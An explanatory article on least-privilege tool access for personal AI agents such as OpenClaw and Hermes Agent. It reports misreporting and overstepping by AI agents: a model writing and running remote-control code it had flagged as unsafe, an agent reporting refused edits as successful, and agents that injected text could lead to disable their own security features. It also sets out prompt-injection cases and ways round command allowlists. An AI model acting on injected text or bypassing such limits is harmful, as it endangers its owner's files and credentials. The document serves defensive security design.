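# Least-privilege tool access for personal AI agents on messaging apps

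## What happens when a chat message reaches an agent that has tools?

A personal AI agent on a messaging app is a program that its owner messages like a contact and that can act on those messages. A large language model produces text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into actions, such as reading a file, running a command, opening a web page or scheduling a job. Each function that the model can call through this software is a tool. The program runs all the time, usually on a computer its owner controls, so the owner can change files on a home computer by sending a message from elsewhere. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes people who send emails, manage calendars and check in to flights this way.

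The operator is the person who installs the agent, owns the accounts it uses and sets its permissions. One of the operator's first decisions is which tools to switch on. The usual security advice is least privilege, which means switching on only the tools the agent needs for its job. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* recommends this to companies, but also observes that people who deploy agents frequently ignore it because an agent with fewer permissions is less useful. Judging the advice requires knowing what a message can make the agent do.

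### OpenClaw and Hermes Agent

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. According to his post introducing the current name on the OpenClaw website, the project was first called WhatsApp Relay, then Clawd (or Clawdbot), a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider, it briefly became Moltbot. Business Today's *The lobster sheds its shell for the third time* (2026) dates the switch to OpenClaw to 30 January 2026. Two weeks later Steinberger joined OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reported that the project would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. Version 2.0, which InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) covered in September, changed installation, memory, automations, plugins and security. By November, according to Xataka's *Hace un año instalé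 OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, NVIDIA, Google and Perplexity had launched similar agents, and Xiaomi and LG had built theirs directly on OpenClaw.

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is also open source. On its launch page, *The agent that grows with you*, Nous Research invites people to install the agent on a machine and give it access to their messaging accounts. At launch it worked with Telegram, Discord, Slack and WhatsApp and had more than 40 built-in tools. By 27 June 2026, Nous Research's *Architecture* listed 20 platform adapters and more than 70 tools in about 28 toolsets, bundles of tools that an operator switches on or off together. Both programs change from month to month, so any statement about their settings needs a date.

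### The path of one message

Suppose the operator opens Telegram and asks, "What is on my calendar tomorrow?"

Telegram, the channel, passes the message to the gateway, the long-running program that connects chat apps to the agent. In Hermes, one background process is the gateway for every platform, and each platform has an adapter that converts incoming messages into a common internal format.

The gateway then checks the sender. As of 26 August 2026, Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway* states that Hermes by default accepts only people whom the operator has put on a list of allowed users or approved through a one-time pairing code. If the sender passes, the gateway looks up the chat's stored conversation, called the session, and starts the agent with that history. OpenClaw also queues the runs within a session so that two messages in quick succession do not interfere with each other.

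Next the software assembles the context, meaning everything the model will receive. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop* as of 23 October 2026, the standing part of OpenClaw's context consists of a base prompt, text about skills (written instructions for recurring jobs), background files from the agent's workspace and any settings for the particular run. The software adds the conversation so far, the new message and a description of each available tool. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model has no access to any history or capability that the software leaves out of the context.

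Tool policy is the operator's set of rules about which tools a run may use. As of 12 October 2026, OpenClaw applies this policy before it calls the model, and OpenClaw's *Overview* specifies that the model does not receive the descriptions of tools that the policy removes.

The model can now produce either a reply or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the values to run it with. The software intercepts the call and carries it out, so the model never opens a file or contacts a server itself. A further check can stop the call before it runs. In OpenClaw, a plugin can block the call, and an approval prompt can hold back a risky command until someone allows it.

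The operator decides which tool answers the calendar question. Neither project's overview of its built-in tools lists one for calendars. The operator could install a plugin that can only read calendar entries, or let the agent run a calendar program from the terminal. The two look identical in the chat, but the terminal also lets the agent run every other command that the machine accepts from it, none of which helps answer the question.

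Once the tool has run, the software appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals*, as of 2 May 2026, describes the same cycle for Hermes, which repeats until the model produces a final text. The calendar question might take two model calls. A larger request can take many more, and OpenClaw's default limit for one run was 48 hours as of October 2026. The gateway then sends the answer back through Telegram and saves the exchange, which becomes part of the context for the next message. As of August 2026, Hermes never resets a session by default, although it compresses long ones, so what the agent reads today can still be in the model's context next week.

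### Prompt injection

Now suppose that one of tomorrow's entries came from a stranger's invitation. The operator didn't write or check the entry's description, so it is untrusted content, and the calendar tool has just copied it into the model's context. If the description contains a request, the model may act on it.

This is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes the model follow someone else's instructions. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, trace it to typical systems feeding the model their own instructions together with untrusted outside text. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, call it indirect prompt injection when the instructions arrive inside a web page, email, document or tool output, as with the calendar invitation. The sender check doesn't stop these attacks, because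 the operator did send the message that started the run.

A language model can't reliably keep instructions and data apart. A database can receive a query and the values to search for through separate slots, so a value that looks like a command is still treated as a value. A language model processes its whole context as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it works with. The software marks which parts are standing instructions, user turns and tool results, but these markers are part of the same sequence, and only training makes the model give some parts more weight than others. The resulting tendency can be strong, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which outside text imitates the markers, blurring the boundary between the user's words and a tool's output.

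The difficulty grows when people deliberately ask an agent to follow instructions in an email, as in "Read Anna's email and do what she asks." A rule against acting on anything found in an email would block that request, so the model has to judge, sentence by sentence, what the operator would want done.

The IBM researchers behind the penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to expose weaknesses) found a case of this in 2025 when they tested an assistant that diagnosed software bugs from written reports. When a report disagreed with the actual code, the assistant often treated the report as correct. The researchers could also hide text in a report so that the web page did not display it but the model still received it in full. The assistant ran on open-source models of that time, so the result does not show how often current models would fail. In his January 2026 post, Steinberger called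 prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry and advised users to choose strong models and study the project's security guidance.

### Least privilege

If nobody can guarantee which tool calls a model will produce, the dependable place to limit them is the software that carries them out. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for shared systems. One of them is least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An agent that only answers questions about the calendar would therefore get a read-only calendar tool and no terminal.

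Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, supports the advice to start with few tools and add more later. They argued that access should be off unless someone grants it, because people then notice mistakes. An operator who forgets to grant a needed tool finds out the first time the agent fails at a task, but may never notice an unneeded tool that was left on, since nothing goes wrong in normal use.

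The least-privilege rule is harder to apply to a chat agent than its wording suggests because a personal agent, unlike a calendar program, has no single job. Its job is whatever its owner types next, and a calendar question requires far fewer tools than sorting out a year of tax papers. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design violates one, the designer should look again and either account for the trouble or establish that it is unimportant.

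### Permission, authority and the confused deputy

A list of enabled tools can also understate what an agent can do. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do directly to the things it can access, while authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. In the paper's example, Bob has no permission to read a file, but he has the authority to read it because Alice, who does have permission, sends him copies of the text. Similarly, a chat agent whose only tool writes files has the authority to publish if it can write to a folder that another program uploads to a website.

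Miller and Shapiro found it unclear whether the 1975 principle asks for the least permission or the least authority, and they considered the difference enormous. They illustrated it with two ways to copy a file on a Unix system. The ordinary copy command receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it needs access to every file its user could name. Alternatively, the shell opens the two files and passes only those to a simpler program, which could work without access to anything else. Using the terminal to reach the calendar resembles the copy command, and the read-only plugin is closer to the alternative.

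*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can happen when a program has more access than the people who use it. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler had a special licence to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and this destroyed the billing information. The compiler had authority from both the user and the licence, but no way to specify which to use for a given file.

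A stranger can request a private document in a calendar invitation, and a chat agent may send it using the operator's access. The software receives a tool call with the tool's name and values, but the call doesn't have to include anything that shows whether the request came from the operator's message or the invitation.

Hardy's remedy was to let a request carry its own permission, so that a user who names an output file must also hand over the right to write to it. In his diagnosis, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. To foresee the danger, someone would have had to check every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. An operator who adds tools over time faces the same problem, because a new tool can make an older, apparently harmless one dangerous, as when an agent that reads private files gains a way to send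 messages.

### Six capabilities

Six kinds of tool produce most of the effects a message can have on the operator's machine and beyond it. The tool names come from OpenClaw as of 12 October 2026 and from Nous Research's *Tools & Toolsets* as of 22 November 2026.

| Capability | What it lets the agent do | In OpenClaw | In Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Run commands, by default on the owner's own machine in Hermes | `exec`, `process` | `terminal`, `process` |
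| Files | Read and change files | `read`, `write`, `edit`, `apply_patch` | `read_file`, `write_file`, `patch` |
| Code execution | Run a program that the model has just written | `code_execution` | `execute_code` |
| Browsing | Search the web, fetch pages and operate a browser | `web_search`, `web_fetch`, `browser` | `web_search`, `web_extract`, `browser_exec` |
| Scheduling | Start work later, with no new message from anyone | `cron` | `cronjob` |
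| Delegation | Start a second agent run, a subagent, and give it part of the task | `sessions_spawn`, `subagents` | `delegate_task` |

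## Whose words can steer the agent's tools?

Two groups of people can influence what an agent does with its tools. Some can start a run by messaging the agent. Others only wrote something the model reads during a run, such as a quoted message or an attached document, and may have no access to the agent. As of September 2026, OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* distinguishes the settings for trigger authorisation, which decide who can start a run, from those for context visibility, which decide what extra text reaches the model with the message.

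### Who can start a run

As of September 2026, OpenClaw had four policies for direct messages. Under the default policy, called pairing, a stranger who wrote to the agent received a short code, and the software ignored the message until the operator approved that code. The operator could instead accept only people on an allowlist, accept everyone, or accept nobody. To accept everyone, the operator had to both choose that policy and add a wildcard to the allowlist.

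Hermes has similar parts but runs through them in a fixed order. According to Nous Research's *Security*, as of 25 November 2026, it accepts a sender if one of these conditions holds, checked from the top:

1. The operator has opened this platform to everyone.
2. The operator has approved the sender through pairing.
3. The sender is on the allowlist for this platform.
4. The sender is on the allowlist for all platforms.
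5. The operator has opened all platforms to everyone.

If none of the five conditions holds, Hermes refuses. A new installation with no lists therefore answers nobody, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. But each condition can only admit people, so the most permissive setting always applies. If an operator opens Discord to everyone, an allowlist gives no protection there. Deleting a former flatmate from the Telegram allowlist doesn't block them if they were also approved through pairing, because that approval lasts until the operator revokes it.

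Pairing spares the operator from looking up numeric user IDs. A friend messages the agent, receives a code and sends it to the operator, who approves it from the command line. Hermes's codes have eight characters from a 32-character alphabet, giving about 1.1 trillion combinations, and expire after an hour. Five failed approval attempts lock pairing for an hour. A user can request one code every ten minutes, and each platform can have up to three pending codes. Operators can instead have the agent ignore strangers or send them one polite refusal. For email, Hermes ignores unknown senders by default because inboxes receive so much unrelated mail.

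As of November 2026, OpenClaw's *Pairing* separates chat access from command owner status, which lets someone change the configuration, restart the gateway and approve risky commands. But if no owner exists yet, the first approval from the command line automatically makes the approved sender the owner. An operator who tests pairing with a friend's phone before their own could therefore give the friend control of the installation. In the browser-based control panel, making the sender the owner is a separate option.

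### Group chats

A pairing approval in OpenClaw covers only direct messages. As of October 2026, OpenClaw's *Groups* describes three checks for group messages. The software first checks the overall group policy, which by default blocks every group and sender not on an allowlist. It then checks the allowlists. Finally, it applies the mention gate, which lets a message start a run only if it addresses the agent. Replying to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention on Telegram, Slack and Discord, as does quoting one on WhatsApp, but neither gets a sender past the allowlist.

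The mention gate stops the agent from answering every remark in a busy group. It adds little security, because anyone who has passed the first two checks can mention the agent.

OpenClaw has softened its advice on open groups, where any member can start a run. In May 2026 it called the open policy a last resort. By September its documentation treated the policy as normal for a private room of trusted colleagues, friends or family, and reserved the stricter settings for rooms that strangers can join. The newer advice is more convenient, but it makes the group's membership list part of the agent's security, because anyone who can add people to the group can give them access to the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, as of November 2026, a few work-chat channels already trust everyone in the workspace by default.

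Sender checks can also have bugs. *CVE-2026-35621* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a flaw in OpenClaw before version 2026.3.24 that let a connected client without administrator rights permanently change the allowlists.

### One installation, one trust boundary

Neither project promises to protect the operator from a sender who has passed these checks. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, as of September 2026, supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent with tools has the same power over those tools. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, as of July 2026, likewise treats all accepted senders as equally trusted, and the software does not give callers on the same platform different capabilities. An operator who needs to give them different capabilities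 should run separate copies of the agent with separate allowlists.

The agent usually runs as one process under one operating-system account, with one set of saved logins. When a guest asks it to read a file, the operating system checks only whether the agent's account may read it, much as happened with Hardy's compiler. Giving each person a separate session keeps their conversations apart but, according to OpenClaw's May documentation, does not give them separate rights on the machine.

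Different users' conversations may not be well separated either. In May 2026, OpenClaw's tools for reading stored sessions reached only the current session and any subagents it had started. By September, the default covered every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts, unless the agent ran in a sandbox. A friend with access to an unsandboxed agent could then ask what the owner had been discussing, and the agent could look it up with every setting working correctly.

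The two projects also judge security reports by this boundary. Nous Research counts getting Hermes to do work from outside the allowlist as a vulnerability, but not a successful prompt injection alone. OpenClaw closes reports that assume hostile users share one installation. This is a reasonable limit for a personal assistant, but it means approving a sender is close to giving them use of the agent's tools.

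### The home-directory listing

An early disclosure followed a direct request from a friendly tester, with no attacker or hidden text involved. Clawdbot's *Security*, the documentation as of January 2026 under the project's former name, reports that on "Day 1" the tester asked the agent to list everything in the home directory, and the agent posted the entire directory structure into a group chat. The story already appears in *Security* (2025), a copy of the page from 3 December 2025, so it happened within weeks of the project's start. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Your assistant, your machine, your risk*, attributes the request to "a user", which could mean the owner, but the project's own account is closer to the event and attributes it to a tester.

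The listing contained only names, but the project still counted it as a leak because directory structures reveal what someone is working on, which tools they have configured and how their system is laid out.

Giving the agent no tool for listing files in the group chat would have prevented the leak. Better detection of prompt injection would not have helped, since the request was exactly what it appeared to be, and an allowlist would have helped only if it had excluded the tester. Everyone in a group chat can also read the agent's answer, so the same people would have seen the listing even if the owner had asked for it there.

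The January page describes a second test, in which someone told the agent that Steinberger might be lying to it and invited it to look for clues on the hard drive. The project concluded that friends, as well as strangers, can talk an agent into exploring files. It summed up most failures of this kind as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

### Separate numbers, accounts and agents

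On WhatsApp, OpenClaw uses the operator's own account, not a separate bot user, unless the operator sets up another account. By default, the agent can therefore see every group the operator belongs to. As of September 2026, OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* suggests giving the agent its own phone number to keep personal conversations out of its reach.

For an agent shared by a company team, the May 2026 documentation went further, recommending a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container with its own operating-system user, browser profile and accounts. It also advised against signing the agent in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account or password manager. Separate accounts reduce the amount of text that reaches the agent. They don't make the tools less powerful, but they limit the damage from misuse because the terminal or browser can reach less that is worth taking.

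An operator can also run several agents for different audiences. OpenClaw's May examples included a personal agent with full access, a family agent that could only read files inside a sandbox, and a public agent with no file or terminal tools. Separate agents fit least privilege better than one shared agent because each has a narrower job. For people who might attack one another, OpenClaw still calls for separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

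### Text that arrives with a permitted message

The sender checks don't examine who wrote the other text the model reads. When the owner replies to someone else's message, the chat app supplies the quoted text, and OpenClaw passes it to the model by default. It does the same with forwarded messages and earlier messages in a thread. In a group with a mention gate, messages that don't mention the agent don't start a run, but the software stores them and includes them as background when someone does mention it. A group member outside the allowlist can therefore get text to the model by posting a message and waiting for someone to mention the agent.

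OpenClaw's context visibility setting can limit the surrounding text included in the agent's context. As of October 2026, it had three values. The default keeps all the surrounding text, a stricter value keeps only text from senders on the allowlist, and an intermediate value also keeps a message that the accepted sender has explicitly quoted. The operator can also limit how many past messages the software includes, or exclude them all.

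The setting filters messages by who posted them, not who wrote them, so an article the owner pastes into the chat counts as the owner's own message. The setting also applies only to what the chat app supplies, so it has no effect on pages the agent fetches or files it opens. For attached documents, OpenClaw's May documentation says the software extracts the text and surrounds it with markers that label it as untrusted. The markers may help the model judge the text, but the text still reaches the model.

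Direct messages can mix in the same way. As of September 2026, OpenClaw by default put everyone's direct messages into one shared session, so that an owner could switch devices or apps and continue the same conversation. If the operator had also paired a guest, the model read the guest's messages as part of the history when the owner next wrote. Four months earlier, the command-line setup had given each sender a separate session unless the operator chose otherwise. By September it left the shared default in place, although OpenClaw's security audit recommended separate sessions when it detected several people writing.

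### Per-sender tool rules

OpenClaw's `toolsBySender` setting lets the operator give people different tools within one installation, which Hermes's policy rules out. OpenClaw's *Configuration*, as of October 2026, explains that the software takes the sender's identity from the channel's adapter and ignores any claim in the message, so typing "I am the owner" has no effect. The operator can identify people by account ID, phone number, username or display name. IDs are the safest choice for granting extra tools, because people can change their usernames and display names.

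In a group, a rule for a particular sender overrides the rule for the whole group, which overrides the defaults for all groups. A guest can't get around their restrictions by having the agent start a subagent, because the subagent inherits them. People who aren't owners can't use the scheduling tool or the tool that manages the gateway, whatever the configuration.

The setting considers only the person whose message started the run. In OpenClaw's words, it "does not authenticate other content in the model prompt". *Hardened baselines* lists this other content as quoted text, earlier group messages, forwarded and fetched content, attachments and tool results. It concludes that another person's text can influence a run the owner started, and describes the rules as an extra layer of defence, not as isolation between hostile users.

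### An owner, a guest and a pasted article

Suppose an owner and a guest share a Telegram group with the agent. Both are on the allowlist, and the agent responds only to mentions. The operator has removed the terminal, code-execution and file tools for the group, but a rule restores the terminal for the owner's account ID. Everyone can use web search.

The guest now pastes in a stranger's article that includes a request to AI agents to run a command.

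| What happens next | Whose tools the run has | Could the article cause a command to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentions the agent | No run starts | No, but the software keeps the text |
| The guest asks the agent for a summary | The guest's: web search, no terminal | No |
| The owner asks the agent for a summary | The owner's: web search and terminal | Yes, if the model follows the sentence |

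When the guest asks for the summary, the per-sender rule works as intended. The article may completely fool the model, but the run has no terminal, so the worst outcome is a misleading summary or an unwanted search. When the owner makes the same request, the run includes both the stranger's sentence and the terminal. The stranger, who has never been in the group, could then trigger a command that the guest could not run even by asking for it directly.

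Stricter context visibility doesn't help here because the guest is on the allowlist, so the article stays in the background. If the operator took the guest off the list, the setting would remove the article, but the owner could bring it back by pasting it into a new message.

A more reliable change is to remove the terminal from the group for everyone, including the owner, and use it only in direct messages. OpenClaw documents a similar setup, with full tools in the owner's direct messages and a sandbox with few tools for groups. Permissions then depend on where the conversation happens, and the owner's presence in the group no longer makes other members' posts more dangerous. The guest's direct messages, if the operator allows them, need a separate session and their own tool restrictions.

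The owner can still undo this by forwarding the article to the agent privately, where the terminal is enabled. For that case, OpenClaw's May documentation suggested having a second agent, with read-only tools or none, read the untrusted text and pass a summary to the main agent. The main agent then no longer receives the stranger's exact words, but the summary can still repeat an instruction that the second agent failed to recognise.

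## What do file access, a terminal and code execution let a message do?

Once someone's words can steer an agent's run, the harm they can do depends on the tools in that run. File tools, a terminal and code execution all act on the machine where the agent runs. On an ordinary installation, a terminal can do everything the other two can, even though the three look like separate permissions in a settings menu. A program that the model writes and runs locally can do nearly everything a terminal can.

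The tools overlap because the operating system checks only the rights of the agent's account, whichever tool makes the request. Eykholt and colleagues studied OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 and found that the agent typically runs with the host user's privileges. On a home computer that user is usually the owner, so programs the agent runs can open the owner's documents, start other software and use saved logins.

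### File access

Nous Research's undated *Toolsets Reference* lists four tools in Hermes's file toolset, which read a file, search files, write a whole file and change part of a file. OpenClaw's file group has one tool for reading files and three for changing them.

If the operator asks, "How much was the plumber's invoice?", the agent needs only to search one folder and read one document. With the ordinary file tools, the same message, or a sentence hidden in the invoice, could also lead it to a tax return, a diary or one of the plain-text files in which many programs keep passwords and access keys. Whatever the agent reads enters the model's context and may appear in the chat reply. Unless the model runs on the operator's own hardware, the text also goes to the company that hosts the model. Reading doesn't change the files, but as the home-directory listing showed, an agent can disclose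 information after reading very little.

Write access also lets an agent destroy or falsify files. An agent tidying a folder of notes can overwrite the wrong one, and an agent that follows an instruction from a stranger can change the bank account number in a draft invoice.

The invoice question needs only read access. In Hermes, the operator can switch off individual tools within a toolset, so the agent can keep reading and searching files without the two writing tools. In OpenClaw, the operator has to deny every file-changing tool by name. According to OpenClaw, as of October 2026, allowing `write` also allowed `apply_patch` for compatible models, but denying only `write` left `apply_patch` available, so the agent could still edit files.

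A second way to limit access is to confine the file tools to one folder. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, also undated, describes an optional setting, `workspaceOnly`, that keeps them inside the agent's workspace. By default the limit applies only to `apply_patch`, so the other file tools can reach outside the workspace until the operator turns `workspaceOnly` on. The folder also has to be narrow, and OpenClaw advises against using the home directory as a workspace, partly because it contains the agent's own settings and stored state.

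A folder limit works only in the tools that check it. OSV's *CVE-2026-35658* (2026) records that before version 2026.3.2, OpenClaw's image tool did not check the `workspaceOnly` setting, so it could read files that the other file tools would have refused, even when the operator had set the limit correctly.

### Hermes's protected paths and safe folder

Hermes combines a list of forbidden locations with an optional safe folder. As of 25 November 2026, its two writing tools refused to change the places where an operating system keeps credentials, such as the folders for SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) and cloud accounts. They also refused to change most of Hermes's own stores of secrets. The refusal is immediate, and nobody can override it from the chat. The model may still report that the edit succeeded, so Hermes adds a footer about file changes by default. Nous Research tells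 operators to trust the footer over the model's summary.

The operator can set `HERMES_WRITE_SAFE_ROOT` to one or more safe folders. The writing tools can then change files only inside those folders, and not in any forbidden places within them. Without this setting, the writing tools can change files anywhere the account can, except in the forbidden places.

Both measures mainly restrict writing. Hermes has some separate limits on reading. Its file tools won't open the project files, usually named `.env`, where developers keep passwords and keys, although they can create or edit them. On Windows they also reject a class of special paths, because looking one up can make the computer try to log in to another machine and so leak a hash of the user's password. The safe folder, however, doesn't restrict reading. If an operator sets it to the invoices folder, these tools can't change files elsewhere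 on the disk, but they can still read a diary two folders away.

Nous Research says the list of denied paths restricts only the file tools. The terminal runs as the same operating-system user and "can still `cat` or overwrite denied paths via shell commands" (`cat` prints a file). Nous Research rightly concludes that the list reduces accidental damage and gives the model a clear signal to stop, but does not contain a hostile or compromised agent. An operator who wants to block all access to those paths also has to remove the terminal and local code execution.

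### The terminal

A terminal tool runs text from the model as a command, much as if the owner had typed it. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* describes its terminal tool as a "mutating shell surface" whose commands can create, edit or delete files wherever the machine or sandbox permits. The document is undated but refers to version 2026.3.31, so it describes the software after March 2026.

Through a terminal, a message can cause the agent to install software, stop a running program, copy a folder to another computer or send an email with whatever mail program is already set up, even if the agent has no separate email tool. If the agent's account can use `sudo` to run commands as the machine's administrator without typing a password, a message can affect the whole machine. Eykholt and colleagues point out that someone who took over an OpenClaw session on such a machine could change user passwords and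 keep control of it.

The same researchers say an injected instruction could also, in theory, lead OpenClaw to alter its own configuration or code and switch off its security features one after another. They think no single bug fix would remove this risk, because it comes from letting the agent act as the user. Nous Research recommends running Hermes's terminal on a separate computer over SSH so that the agent can't modify its own code.

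The terminal also bypasses network limits that apply to other tools. As of November 2026, Hermes's page-fetching tool refused by default to open addresses on the local network, such as those of a household's router or storage drive. A terminal command could open the same addresses because Hermes does not check addresses there. This gap matters more on a rented server, because cloud companies often provide an internal address from which programs on the server can obtain access keys. Nous Research lists the terminal as the only route on which Hermes does not try to block requests to that address.

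Commands can also keep running after the conversation that started them ends. In OpenClaw, a background command continues after the agent has answered, and on some Linux systems the model can request one that survives a restart of the gateway. An older copy of OpenClaw's *Exec tool* gives a default limit of 30 minutes per command, which the model can disable for a single call. An operator who ends the chat after noticing something odd may still have to look for the process separately.

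### Why a terminal contains the other two

An agent with a terminal can do what the file and code execution tools allow, even when the operator has switched both off. Every common operating system has commands that print, search, overwrite and delete files. A command can also start Python or another interpreter and hand it a program. If that interpreter is missing, a command can often install it, and the command language is itself a programming language. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, switching off the other two tools withdraws two permissions but leaves the agent's authority unchanged.

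OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that an agent denied the three editing tools can still edit files if it has a terminal, because tool policy filters tools by name and does not inspect what a command does. For a read-only agent, it advises denying both the tools that change files and the whole runtime group, which contains the terminal, unless the sandbox or some other boundary on the machine already enforces read-only access.

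Removing the file tools but keeping the terminal can make an agent slightly less safe. In Hermes, the file tools have a list of protected paths, refuse to read `.env` files and add a footer that reports changes. A model with only a terminal will do the same work with commands that bypass all three. Hermes checks commands against a list of dangerous patterns before running them, which catches some writes to protected places, but that check is part of the approval prompts.

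### Allowing only certain commands

Many jobs that seem to need a terminal need only one command. For example, answering "Did last night's backup finish?" requires only the backup program's status report. An obvious compromise is to keep the terminal but limit it to a list of allowed commands. OpenClaw has a mode that does this, and any command not on the list fails.

One of the IBM penetration tests from 2025 shows how a list of approved commands can fail. The bug-fixing assistant's terminal could run only commands on such a list, which the developers had drawn from those that agents often used in benchmark tests, leaving out any they considered dangerous. They had also banned certain options of the approved commands and blocked the symbols that send a command's output into a file. Eykholt and colleagues still got the assistant to run arbitrary commands, because two common utilities on the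 list, one for editing text and one for finding files, have lesser-known features that start other programs. The developers had banned one such feature of the file finder but missed a second that did almost the same thing.

A list of forbidden commands can also be bypassed. Hermes lets operators write patterns that block matching commands in every mode. Nous Research cautions that the patterns can miss commands that use variables, renamed programs or scripts, and recommends operating-system permissions and isolation for anyone who needs real containment.

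Approving commands by name is too coarse, because a single program can have dozens of options, and some of them give as much access as a terminal. OpenClaw's "safe bins" setting comes closer to approving a fixed command. It covers programs that take their data only from standard input, the text stream they receive when they start, and the operator can also limit how many arguments and which options each program may receive. A program restricted this way resembles the simpler of Miller and Shapiro's two copying programs, which received its files already open.

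An even narrower grant for the backup question is a small plugin that runs the one status command and accepts no text from the model. The model controls only when the command runs, because the plugin's author has fixed everything else. The operator has to do some work for each job, which is presumably why people grant terminal access instead, but an injected instruction can use the plugin only to check the backup status again.

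### Code execution

Code execution tools let the model write a program and have the software run it. Hermes's version, `execute_code`, exists largely for efficiency. Nous Research's *Code Execution (Programmatic Tool Calling)*, an undated page, describes these steps:

1. The model writes a Python script.
2. Hermes starts the script as a separate process, called a child process, on the machine where the agent runs.
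3. The script can call seven Hermes tools through a local connection: web search, page fetching, the four file tools and the terminal.
4. Hermes returns to the model only what the script prints.

If the operator asks which of 40 bank statements mention a certain shop, the script can search them and print the three matching file names without loading all 40 into the model's context. By default, a script can run for up to five minutes and make up to 50 tool calls.

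The tool-call limit does little to restrict what a script can do, since a Python program doesn't have to go through Hermes's tools. It can use Python's standard library to open a file, delete a folder or start another program directly through the operating system. These operations bypass both the file tools' list of protected paths and the patterns that Hermes checks terminal commands against. Searching the script for suspicious words would help only partly, because a program can put a command together while it runs.

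Nous Research gives this as the reason for a rule about messaging channels. As of November 2026, when a request came through one of these channels, Hermes asked for approval once, for the whole script, before starting it, and didn't run the script without approval. The software could not reliably step in later. When someone typed a request at the computer itself, Hermes asked for approval only for the terminal calls the script made through Hermes.

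Hermes also has a "strict" mode, which starts a script in a temporary folder so that it won't pick up project files by accident. This does not sandbox the script, which can still open a file by giving its full path. Nous Research says that scripts can use the same credentials and tools in both modes.

The second IBM test found the same overlap between code and commands in a commercial platform where users built their own chatbots. One of the available tools was a Python interpreter, and the testers could run system commands through it. When they asked for code that would give them remote control of the machine, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A newer model might refuse more often, but the interpreter would still allow the same commands.

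OpenClaw's `code_execution` is a much weaker tool with a similar name. According to OpenClaw's *Code execution*, an undated page, the program runs on servers of the AI company xAI, keeps nothing between calls and has no access to local files or the owner's shell. It is a good example of a narrower grant for tasks such as adding up expenses or plotting a chart. The agent still has to send the expenses to xAI, but a malicious program running on those servers can't open the diary on the owner's machine.

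A tool's name doesn't reveal where its code runs, so an operator has to find out. OpenClaw has a separate feature called code mode, in which the model calls its tools by writing code. It was off by default as of October 2026. When it is on, the default executor runs on the operator's machine and, according to OpenClaw, does not provide security isolation. A hardened alternative is available, but the operator has to select it.

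### Filtering secrets from child processes

Programs often receive passwords and access keys through environment variables, named values that a process passes by default to every program it starts. The gateway needs several of these credentials, such as the model provider key and the Telegram account token. Unless the software removes them first, every command and script the agent starts inherits them, and a one-line script could print them into the chat.

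Hermes removes many of these values first. How many depends on the kind of child process, as of November 2026:

| Child process | Environment variables it receives by default |
|---|---|
| `execute_code` script | A short list of harmless ones, and none whose name contains a word such as KEY, TOKEN or PASSWORD |
| Terminal command on the operator's machine | All except Hermes's own, such as provider keys and gateway tokens |
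| Terminal command in a Docker container or over SSH | None from the operator's machine |
| MCP server (a separate program that supplies extra tools) | Basic system settings and whatever the operator lists for that server |

The local terminal has the loosest filter of the four. If the operator keeps a work database password in an ordinary variable, a script won't receive it but a terminal command will.

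The filters deliberately let some variables through, because some jobs need a key. Operators can name variables to allow. A skill can also declare the variables it needs, which Hermes passes automatically once the skill is loaded, so installing a skill can give later scripts and commands access to more variables. Hermes never lets its own provider keys through this way. Nous Research has also tightened the script filter, which used to pass every variable whose name began with `HERMES_`, including some web addresses that worked like passwords but whose variable names didn't indicate it.

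A larger limit is that the filter covers the environment but not the disk. Nous Research advises operators to keep their keys in a file in Hermes's home folder. The file tools refuse to open that file, but a local script running as the same user can open it with Python's own functions if the script's author knows where it is. The filter still stops a script from accidentally exposing keys when it prints its settings for debugging.

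An optional OpenClaw design, off by default, goes further by giving a command a placeholder instead of the real key. When the command sends a web request, a small local program called a proxy replaces the placeholder with the key before forwarding the request. The command never holds the key, and OpenClaw revokes the placeholder when the command ends, so a stolen placeholder has no lasting value. However, the command can still do whatever the key allows. If the key allows deleting files from an online drive, a misled agent can delete them while the command is running.

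### How file writing can become code execution

Switching off the terminal and code execution doesn't always keep a message from running code, because the agent can still use its file tools to write code that another program runs. Many programs load files when they start. A shell reads a start-up script each time someone opens a terminal window, a desktop reads a list of programs to launch at login, and an editor loads its plugins. Anyone who can write to one of those files can make code run at the next start with the account's full rights. That may be days later, when the agent may not be running.

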